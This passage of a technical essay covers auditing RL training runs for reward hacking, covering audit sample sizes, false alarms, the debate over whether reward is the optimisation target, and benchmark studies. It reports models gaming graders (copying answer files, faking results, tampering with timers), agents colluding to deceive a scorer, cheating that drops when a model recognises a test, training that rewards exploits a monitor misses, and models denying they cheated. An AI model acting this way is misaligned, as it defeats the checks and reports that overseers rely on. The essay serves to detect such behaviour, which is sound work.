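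This test was much easier than monitoring a real run. It used supervised fine-tuning on exploits instead of reinforcement learning. Eight of the ten negative cases came from models trained on other data, so the method mainly had to distinguish a model trained to exploit from models that weren't. The estimate averaged over all types also fell a thousandfold between checkpoints 6 and 15 while the measured rate rose, so a slope through two or three points can easily mislead.

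Other methods choose the second model differently. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) steers a model's activations toward harmful outputs and can switch back to the original model partway through a response, which makes the weights less variable. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the model's parameters to make a chosen event more common, with a penalty that keeps the new model from concentrating on a few versions of the event. The paper tests more than 300 events, some as rare as 1 in a billion. For the rarest events in one group, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling. The models tested had only about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. Someone also has to define the event in advance, so the method can't find an exploit that nobody has thought of.

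*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates from the riskiest queries in a small sample, without using a second model. Its forecasts from 900 samples to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the actual value for 86% of the misuse cases. But those forecasts are for a fixed model, and training changes the model at every step.

### What to audit and how often

Only accepted responses need regular audits, because an exploit has to earn reward to spread. A stricter grader, such as a longer test suite that the model can't access, can check all of them automatically. Someone should then read a sample of the responses that only the training grader accepts, and a smaller random sample of those that both graders accept, since an exploit may pass both. The developer should keep these results out of the reward, or the model may learn to exploit the stricter grader too. For the same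 reason, an audit-based correction needs a separate set of audits.

If a share r of responses are exploits, n random audits find at least one with probability 1 − (1 − r)^n. A 95% chance of finding one takes about 3/r audits.

| Exploits among audited responses | Audits for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

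Auditing only accepted responses can greatly reduce the number of audits needed. In the coding example, on problems that the model solves honestly 5% of the time, rewarded exploits make up about 0.4% of all responses but 7% of accepted ones. To have a 95% chance of finding one, an auditor would have to check about 770 random responses but only 40 accepted ones. Either way, the model has to write about 750 responses, or three steps' worth.

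How often to audit depends on how quickly an exploit can grow once it is common enough to find. By the growth law derived earlier, an exploit that starts at 1 in 1,000 responses and reaches half of them at step 100 is only at 1 in 100 around step 89. Audits every 20 steps could miss the whole rise from 1 in 100 to half. Auditing 300 accepted responses every five steps would usually give two chances to catch the exploit before it dominates. If the model produces fewer than 300 accepted responses in five steps, the developer can audit them all. The hack rate in Beigi and colleagues' main run climbed over about 60 steps, so a developer who has seen similar runs may be able to audit less often.

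The developer can ask a saved checkpoint the three questions about the grader every 20 steps or so, using examples of every exploit on their list. A rising score is a reason to audit more often.

### False alarms and misses

Honest mistakes that the training grader accepts will produce some disagreements in every audit. If they make up 2% of accepted responses, an audit of 300 finds six on average, but about one audit in 50 finds twelve or more by chance. With 60 audits in a 300-step run, an alarm set at twelve disagreements would go off about once even with no exploit. Requiring two such audits in a row cuts the chance of a false alarm to roughly 2% per run. If an exploit takes up another 4% of accepted responses, each audit has about a 95% chance of reaching twelve. For an exploit that no honest program resembles, such as a replaced test function, a single case is enough to justify reading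 more responses.

A typical false alarm is a steady rate of disagreements in which the code is a real but faulty attempt. A sudden jump in proxy reward can also be harmless. In Sun and colleagues' factory puzzle, the jump came from genuine solutions. When that happens, the stricter grader's score jumps too.

The score based on questions about the grader can raise a different false alarm. Beigi and colleagues copied the model at step 180 and continued training it with the complete tests as the reward. The hack rate fell from 40% to 3%, but the combined score stayed near 0.73, a level that had previously come shortly before heavy hacking. The score still reflected a real vulnerability. When the researchers restored the incomplete tests after 80 steps, the model returned to sustained hacking within 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. When they instead blocked two of the three exploits,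 the model switched to the remaining one. Audits should therefore continue after the developer repairs a grader.

An audit that finds no exploits may have missed some. Finding none in 300 responses is consistent with a rate of up to 1%, and an exploit confined to a few prompts can appear in most responses to them while remaining rare overall. Comparing disagreements by prompt, or by group of similar prompts, helps to find such cases.

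A monitor that reads each response separately can easily miss changes in style. Wang and colleagues gave several AI monitors the records of six runs in which the model had learned to exploit a biased judge, without telling them the true reward. A monitor that looked at individual steps raised no alarm in three of the six, and seeing the reward didn't help. An AI agent that compared early and late responses found the exploit in all six. Its estimate of when the exploit began was inside the reference range in four runs and within six steps of it in the other two. One general-purpose coding agent put the onset at step 158 in a run where the exploit took hold at step 460, and another put it at step 218 in a run where the exploit took hold at about step 116.

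The comparing agent read finished runs, so it could use responses from long after the onset, which a live monitor wouldn't have. All six runs contained an exploit, so these results don't show how often the agent would flag a run without one. People judged the shortcuts fairly consistently when they knew what to look for. Five of the researchers read a description of the shortcut and then labelled 120 responses without seeing their training steps or rewards, and all five agreed on 85. An auditor who doesn't know what to look for can compare responses to the same prompt from early and late in the run and look for features that have become common among the highest-scoring ones.

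## Judging whether a longer or stronger run would find more

If a run ends without its audits finding an exploit, the grader may reward no exploit that the model can write, or it may reward one that the run never reached. The audits may also have missed an exploit.

A developer can test the grader without any training by asking people or a capable model to cheat on purpose and submitting the results. If the grader accepts any of them, the reward is flawed, even if no reward hacking appeared during training. In the runs by Lyu and colleagues that had no planted exploits, none appeared even though the judge was easy to fool. If the grader rejects every attempt, it is at least hard to exploit. Under the hackability theorem, there is little hope of a stronger guarantee for an imperfect proxy.

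### How much a clean run rules out

The coding run in the first section had 300 steps of 256 rollouts. If a reliable stricter grader checked all 76,800 responses and found no rewarded exploit, the rule used for audits implies that the average rate of rewarded exploits was probably below 3 in 76,800, or about 1 in 26,000. A clean audit of only 300 random responses would not rule out any of the three exploits in the example.

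Even the stronger result applies only to runs that aren't much longer than the original. At a rate of 1 in 26,000, a run ten times as long would contain about 30 rewarded exploits. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that their models had an even chance of learning a rare behaviour after about 35 groups with a rewarded success. So after a fully checked, clean run of 300 steps, a model trained for 3,000 steps could still have a substantial chance of learning an exploit. The true rate may be far lower, or zero.

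This calculation assumes that the exploit's rate stays the same until training begins to reward it. An older dispute is partly about whether that assumption is reasonable for longer runs and better models.

### The dispute over what training approaches

In 2022 the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that reward is not what a trained policy optimises. Theorems that guarantee an optimal policy require the learner to keep trying every action in every situation, and no real training run does this. Textbook methods such as value iteration pass value back from a rewarding state to every state that can lead to it, but policy-gradient training strengthens only whatever produced the rewards received during training. If a robot earns reward for putting away trash, training strengthens its habits of recognising and moving trash but gives the robot no reason to think about the button that delivers the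 reward.

Turner also argued that a policy doesn't necessarily pursue reward just because training selects for reward. Training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal in a maze is the only red object, a policy that heads for red objects gets as much reward as one that pursues reward. The policy also affects its own training data. If it never enters the part of the maze with the larger reward, no update will train it to go there.

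*Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* accepts a narrower version of the claim, that current reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily produce a system that acts to maximise its reward function. This version is hard to dispute, but it leaves open how often training produces such a system.

Critics reply that gradient descent still reinforces whatever earns more reward. If a policy sometimes reasons about what the grader will accept, and this earns more than reasoning only about the task, training will strengthen the habit. This doesn't require unusual exploration, because ordinary training data already contain cases where an imperfect grader's scores don't match how well the task was done. Developers also select for reward by replacing methods that stall at a low reward with ones that search better, so methods tend to get closer to the maximum over time.

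The critics' best example comes from meta-learning, where training that doesn't plan can produce a policy that itself learns, adjusting its behaviour to get reward. Suppose an agent chooses between two levers, and only the left one pays. A simple network without memory learns to pull the left lever and keeps pulling it after the payment moves to the right one. A network that receives its past rewards as input, trained with the same policy-gradient method, can learn to respond to the change. It pulls the old lever a few times, gets nothing and switches, without any update to its weights.

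It would count against Turner's view if models began to use an exploit that training had never rewarded as soon as they learned that the grader would accept it. It would count against the critics if a model had learned about an exploit and could carry it out, but did not use it during long, well-tuned runs on a flawed grader. Golechha and colleagues came close to the second case with GPT-OSS models trained on documents about exploits, but the runs were short and the models were small.

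In 2025, Turner acknowledged that the original argument had left out the possibility that pretraining gives a language model thoughts about reward before reinforcement learning begins. Turner added that whether this happens is an empirical question. Much of the original argument depends on the model having no such thoughts at the start.

When judging a clean run, whether training can reach the exploit matters more than whether the model wants reward. A model can learn to replace the test function as a habit, without any concept of reward, because doing so happened to be rewarded. Turner's point about exploration agrees with what earlier sections showed about exploits that a run never samples. The critics warn that a better policy may sample very different behaviors.

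### Larger networks and longer training

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran the first systematic test of the critics' prediction in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, before reinforcement learning was used on large reasoning models. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for four simulated environments: road traffic, a government's response to COVID, insulin dosing for a diabetic patient and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents whose parameter counts varied by a factor of between 100 and 10,000.

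Five of the nine proxies led to a fall in true reward. In four of those cases the fall was sudden. Above some network size, proxy reward rose quickly, true reward dropped, and the agent behaved visibly differently. In the traffic simulation, small networks slowed the other cars slightly to let one merge onto the highway, and only larger ones blocked the on-ramp, as in Laidlaw and colleagues' experiment. In the COVID simulation, whose proxy ignored political cost, larger networks imposed restrictions before the public could see any sign of an outbreak.

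A developer who had tested only the smaller networks would have concluded that these proxies worked. The trend up to that point gave no sign of the drop, and in most cases the proxy and the true reward had a strong positive correlation. However, each network size was a separate training run, so the sudden drops show what happens when a developer moves to a larger model, not how quickly an exploit spreads within one run.

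Pan and colleagues also varied training length in Riverraid. The true reward was for staying alive while moving smoothly, and the proxy gave too little weight to smoothness. True reward rose with the proxy at first, then fell with further training. Yet their summary says that four of the nine proxies caused no misalignment, and one of those four is a Riverraid proxy that gives too little weight to movement. If this is the same proxy, longer training led to misalignment that larger networks did not.

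Two other changes lowered true reward in ways that a developer watching only the proxy would have missed. When Pan and colleagues let the cars control their acceleration more finely, proxy reward stayed about the same and true reward fell. More COVID testing, which gave the agent better information, also left proxy reward about the same and slightly lowered true reward.

More capable agents sometimes did better. Another Riverraid proxy rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points, so the true reward also rose. But some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, which earned them a high proxy reward. An average over agents can therefore look good even when some of them use an exploit.

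These agents learned from simulated rewards without pretraining on text, so they had no prior knowledge of exploits. The experiments support the critics on one point, that a proxy can be adequate for weak optimisers and fail for stronger ones. The experiments can't show how often this happens, because the researchers designed the proxies to be flawed.

### Two models from the same base

A comparison of language models needs to separate the effect of reinforcement learning from differences in size and pretraining. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) does this by comparing DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which share a 671-billion-parameter architecture and the same pretraining. V3's later training relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, while R1-Zero went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

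The benchmark gives a model a file system, a command line and a task with several steps, such as finding records in a server log. Each task can be done honestly but also offers shortcuts. A program replays the full log of the model's actions and flags exploits such as reading the grader's private files or skipping required steps. Exploit rates were 0.6% for V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero, and R1-Zero's rate was higher in all four task families.

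The difference between the matched models is large, but reinforcement learning may not account for all of it. V3's fine-tuning may have taught it to follow instructions properly and so lowered its rate below the base model's, while R1-Zero had no such training. Without the base model's rate, nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from reinforcement learning raising the rate and how much from fine-tuning lowering it. Thaman acknowledges that the two models differ in their whole post-training and describes the result as an association.

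The comparison also measures behaviour on new tasks after training, so it doesn't show whether R1-Zero exploited its graders during training, or which part of training produced the habit. Saved checkpoints from a single run would be better evidence because they would show whether the rate on the same tasks rises with further training. Two runs from the same base, one with a flawed grader and one with a repaired grader, would be better still.

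Among the 13 models that Thaman tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an exploit rate of 0%. Developers typically use reinforcement learning on such models too, so reinforcement learning doesn't always leave a model with a high exploit rate. But each model attempted only 40 separate tasks and 35 chains of linked tasks, so Claude Sonnet 4.5's true rate could still be several percent. To check the detection program, Thaman read 50 runs it had not flagged and found no exploits. With a sample that small, as many as 6% of unflagged runs could still contain one.

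Models with exploit rates near zero on the standard tasks had higher rates on harder versions. Thaman suggests that the models' training suppresses exploits only while they can still find an honest solution. This fits the advantage calculation for hard prompts, though the models were not being trained during the test. A developer who moves from a clean run to harder problems changes the reward available from exploits and possibly how readily the model tries them.

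### Finding exploits by planning

The forecasts in earlier sections treat an exploit as a kind of text that the model writes at some rate. A model that can reason about its grader may almost never use a particular exploit on one task and use it often on the next, because it uses whichever weakness it finds.

In one of Thaman's examples, the task was to prepare data, train a small model and report its accuracy. R1-Zero opened the program that checked submissions and worked out that the program never loaded the trained model. It then wrote an empty model file and a report with invented but plausible scores. In another case, OpenAI's o3 listed the task's directory, found the grader's file of precomputed answers, and copied the answers. This took two commands, while the honest solution took about eight. In 72% of the episodes with exploits, the model gave an explicit rationale in its written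 reasoning, often presenting the shortcut as ordinary problem-solving.

*Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, a post from 2025, collects similar cases. OpenAI's o1-preview had to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. After several failed attempts, it copied the original model and added random noise to make it look fine-tuned. When o3 had to write fast code for a graphics processor, it copied the answer from the reference solution and described this in a comment as a "cheating route". The first version crashed, so o3 repaired it, and later also tampered with the timer.

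In that last case, o3 found, debugged and improved the exploit within one attempt, without any update to its weights. The critics' lever example involves the same kind of search. A rollout in which the model can run commands and read the results contains many small trials, so counting it as one sample greatly understates how much the model searches.

In the coding example, exploit C, the early exit, was forecast to have its onset after more than a million steps because the model wrote it so rarely. Suppose that in 2% of its responses a newer model reasons about how the tests report success, and that this always leads it to write C. The exposure is then 256 × 0.02, or about 5 rewarded exploits per step, and the formula of Lyu and colleagues gives an onset at about step 50, even though the grader and the optimal policy are the same.

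For a model like this, an exploit's reward matters more than it did in the original forecast, because a planner that finds several exploits may choose the one most likely to pass. The optimal policy, which was misleading in the first section, is therefore a better guide here, but it is still unreliable because the model may stop at the first exploit that works.

The habit of examining the grader can also spread faster than any single exploit. Hard-coding earns reward on some problems, exiting early on others and copying answers on others. Each success strengthens the same habit, so training reinforces it more often than any one exploit. A developer can measure the habit by counting responses that, without being prompted to, open the grader's files or reason about what it checks. If 2% of responses did this, a sample of 4,000 would contain about 80 of them, even if the grader in that sample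 had no weakness to exploit.

Such reasoning doesn't always lead to cheating. A model may read the tests to learn what a vague specification means, as a programmer might. Some exploits also begin without a plan. EleutherAI found that most early exploits in its fine-tuned model looked accidental. Forecasts from initial rates remain useful for accidental exploits, fixed strings, and models too weak to inspect their graders.

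A model can also bring a habit of cheating from earlier training. The news report *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes research Anthropic published in August 2026, in which models that learned to cheat during training later went on to more serious misconduct. It also describes a July 2026 incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents, supposedly isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive a benchmark's automatic scorer. Nobody could have estimated the rate of that behaviour by sampling one isolated agent.

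*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested how other agents influence cheating in 17 experiments with six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. The effect carried over to a new problem with an empty shared record, where 70% of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. Propensities to cheat measured in separate rollouts therefore don't apply to training in which agents share their work.

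### Why the newest models cheat less

In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan published evidence that the newest models do not cheat the most, which would be expected if better optimisation always led to more exploits. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks for each of 20 models, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal gives further results and explains that the scenarios cover 11 environments and each variant runs five times.

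| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The intervals are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5), so the order of the best models is uncertain. But chance can't explain the gap between the top and bottom of the table. Opus 5.5 also cheated much less than Opus 5, so cheating evidently doesn't have to rise with capability, and developers can reduce it.

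These scores can't settle the dispute over the limits of training, because the developers may have changed their graders, penalties and training data as well as the amount of optimisation. If they repaired the graders, exploits stopped earning reward, so the scores are weak evidence of what the same models would do in a new run with a flawed grader.

Penalties for detected cheating would have a different effect. Baum (2026) argues in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* that when a monitor is imperfect, further training can make an agent better at evading it. Suppose a passing response earns 1, a failed honest attempt earns 0, and the monitor subtracts 2 whenever it detects an exploit. A test function that always returns True, which the monitor catches 90% of the time, earns −0.8 on average. A test function that checks only the easiest inputs, which the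 monitor catches 20% of the time, earns 0.6. Training would discourage the obvious version and reinforce the subtle one. If half of all responses switched from the first version to the second, the detected cheating rate would fall from 45% to 10% while the real rate stayed the same.

A model might also cheat less because it recognises a test. The most direct evidence is a small experiment by peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*. The test environment contained a deliberate temptation to cheat, and one version of the prompt began with a sentence saying it was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. With that sentence, Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34% to 7%. The same sentence made almost no difference for the earlier Fable 5.1 (57% against 53%).

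On a broader set of such environments, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%. At first peralice thought some flagged runs were grader errors, but found on closer reading that Fable 5.2 had claimed to use slightly different numbers from those in its code. Fable 5.2 also exploited a real flaw in a task from Terminal-Bench, a public benchmark of command-line work. peralice concludes that Fable 5.2 exploits weak graders and overstates its results about as often as Opus 5.5, and that its main improvement is on tests it can recognise. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

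The drop to 7% may have a more innocent explanation, because a sentence about measuring behaviour also tells the model that the user cares how it does the task. *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026) shows how much such information can matter. In Hoang's test, the prompt described the task as an evaluation of the model's own ability at chess, against one of the best chess programs. OpenAI's Astra used a chess engine in all 20 attempts and never disclosed it. When Hoang added a definition of "your own ability" as the model's own knowledge and reasoning, Astra used the engine in none of five attempts and lost. Some of what a benchmark counts as cheating may be a convenient interpretation of unclear instructions, though that is a weaker excuse for not disclosing the engine.

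Clearer instructions help less where the incentive to cheat is stronger. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts. With the ordinary prompt, 37.1% of the successes involved cheating, such as finding a published solution online. Detailed prohibitions and a threat of failure lowered the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more when told not to. The models that still cheated relied less on web searches and more on probing the test infrastructure. This shift resembles the runs in which Lyu and colleagues blocked one exploit and another replaced it.

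The UK AI Security Institute found a similar problem on cyber tasks in July 2026. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five frontier models tested cheated and that most did not admit it when asked. The Gray Swan results are several months newer and use different tasks, so both findings can be right. Together they make it risky to treat a low average on one benchmark as a fixed property of a model.

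The three explanations predict different results in further tests. If better rewards or clearer intentions explain the improvement, a model should stay honest in realistic environments that give no sign of being a test. If the model has mainly learned to avoid a monitor, it will still use exploits the monitor rarely catches. If it behaves well mainly because it recognizes tests, it should cheat more when the signs of a test disappear. The evidence on Fable 5.2 suggests that recognizing tests plays some part for that model. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the published score alone isn't enough to distinguish between the three explanations.

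### What to do after a clean run

Before drawing any conclusion, the developer should look for failed attempts at exploits, because a more capable model might succeed with the same idea. A failed attempt earns no reward and poses little danger in the current run, but such attempts are among the best warnings about a stronger run. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, first searched for hacking by o3 among runs with unusually high scores on a set of research tasks. It then read every run in the three task families where it had found some, and uncovered far more cases because many attempts had failed (*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, 2025).

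The stricter grader may also need to be paired with an AI judge. *EvilGenie* found that additional hidden tests improved detection only slightly, while an AI judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases. Even a strict test suite checks only what the program returns, whereas a judge that reads the code can recognise a replaced test function even when the rest of the solution is correct.

A planted exploit can then show whether the run could have found anything. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) adds exploits to command-line tasks so that a program can reliably detect their use. The benchmark tests finished models, but a developer could do the same in a short training run on a copy of the starting model. If training finds and reinforces a planted exploit of known exposure, the recipe can evidently amplify exploits at that level of exposure, and the absence of others is stronger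 evidence. If training doesn't pick up the planted exploit either, the run may have found nothing only because it was short or its learning rate was low. The copy should not be deployed afterwards, since it may have learned to cheat.

With these checks, a clean run supports the limited conclusion that this starting model, with these prompts, grader and budget, probably had no exploit that was above a certain exposure and that the audits could recognise. A similar run will probably be clean too, but runs of the same recipe vary enough that it is worth repeating the run once or twice. A clean run doesn't show that the grader is sound, and several common changes to the setup make the result out of date.

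| Change | Why the clean result may no longer hold | What to check again |
|---|---|---|
| New starting model | It may know other exploits, or examine the grader more often | Unprompted samples, attempts on request, and how often it reasons about the grader |
| Ten times as many steps or rollouts | An exploit too rare for the first run could earn dozens of rewards | The saved final model's exploit rate, and audits throughout the extra training |
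| Harder tasks | Honest attempts earn less, so accepted exploits gain a larger advantage | The honest success rate and exposure on the new tasks |
| New tools or access to more files | The model can inspect the grader or find its answers | Deliberate attacks on the grader with the same access |
| A repaired or replaced grader | The old acceptance rates no longer apply | Every known exploit, and new attempts to cheat |
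| Agents that share messages or work | One agent's exploit can spread to the others without a weight update | Samples from whole teams, including some that have seen a cheat |
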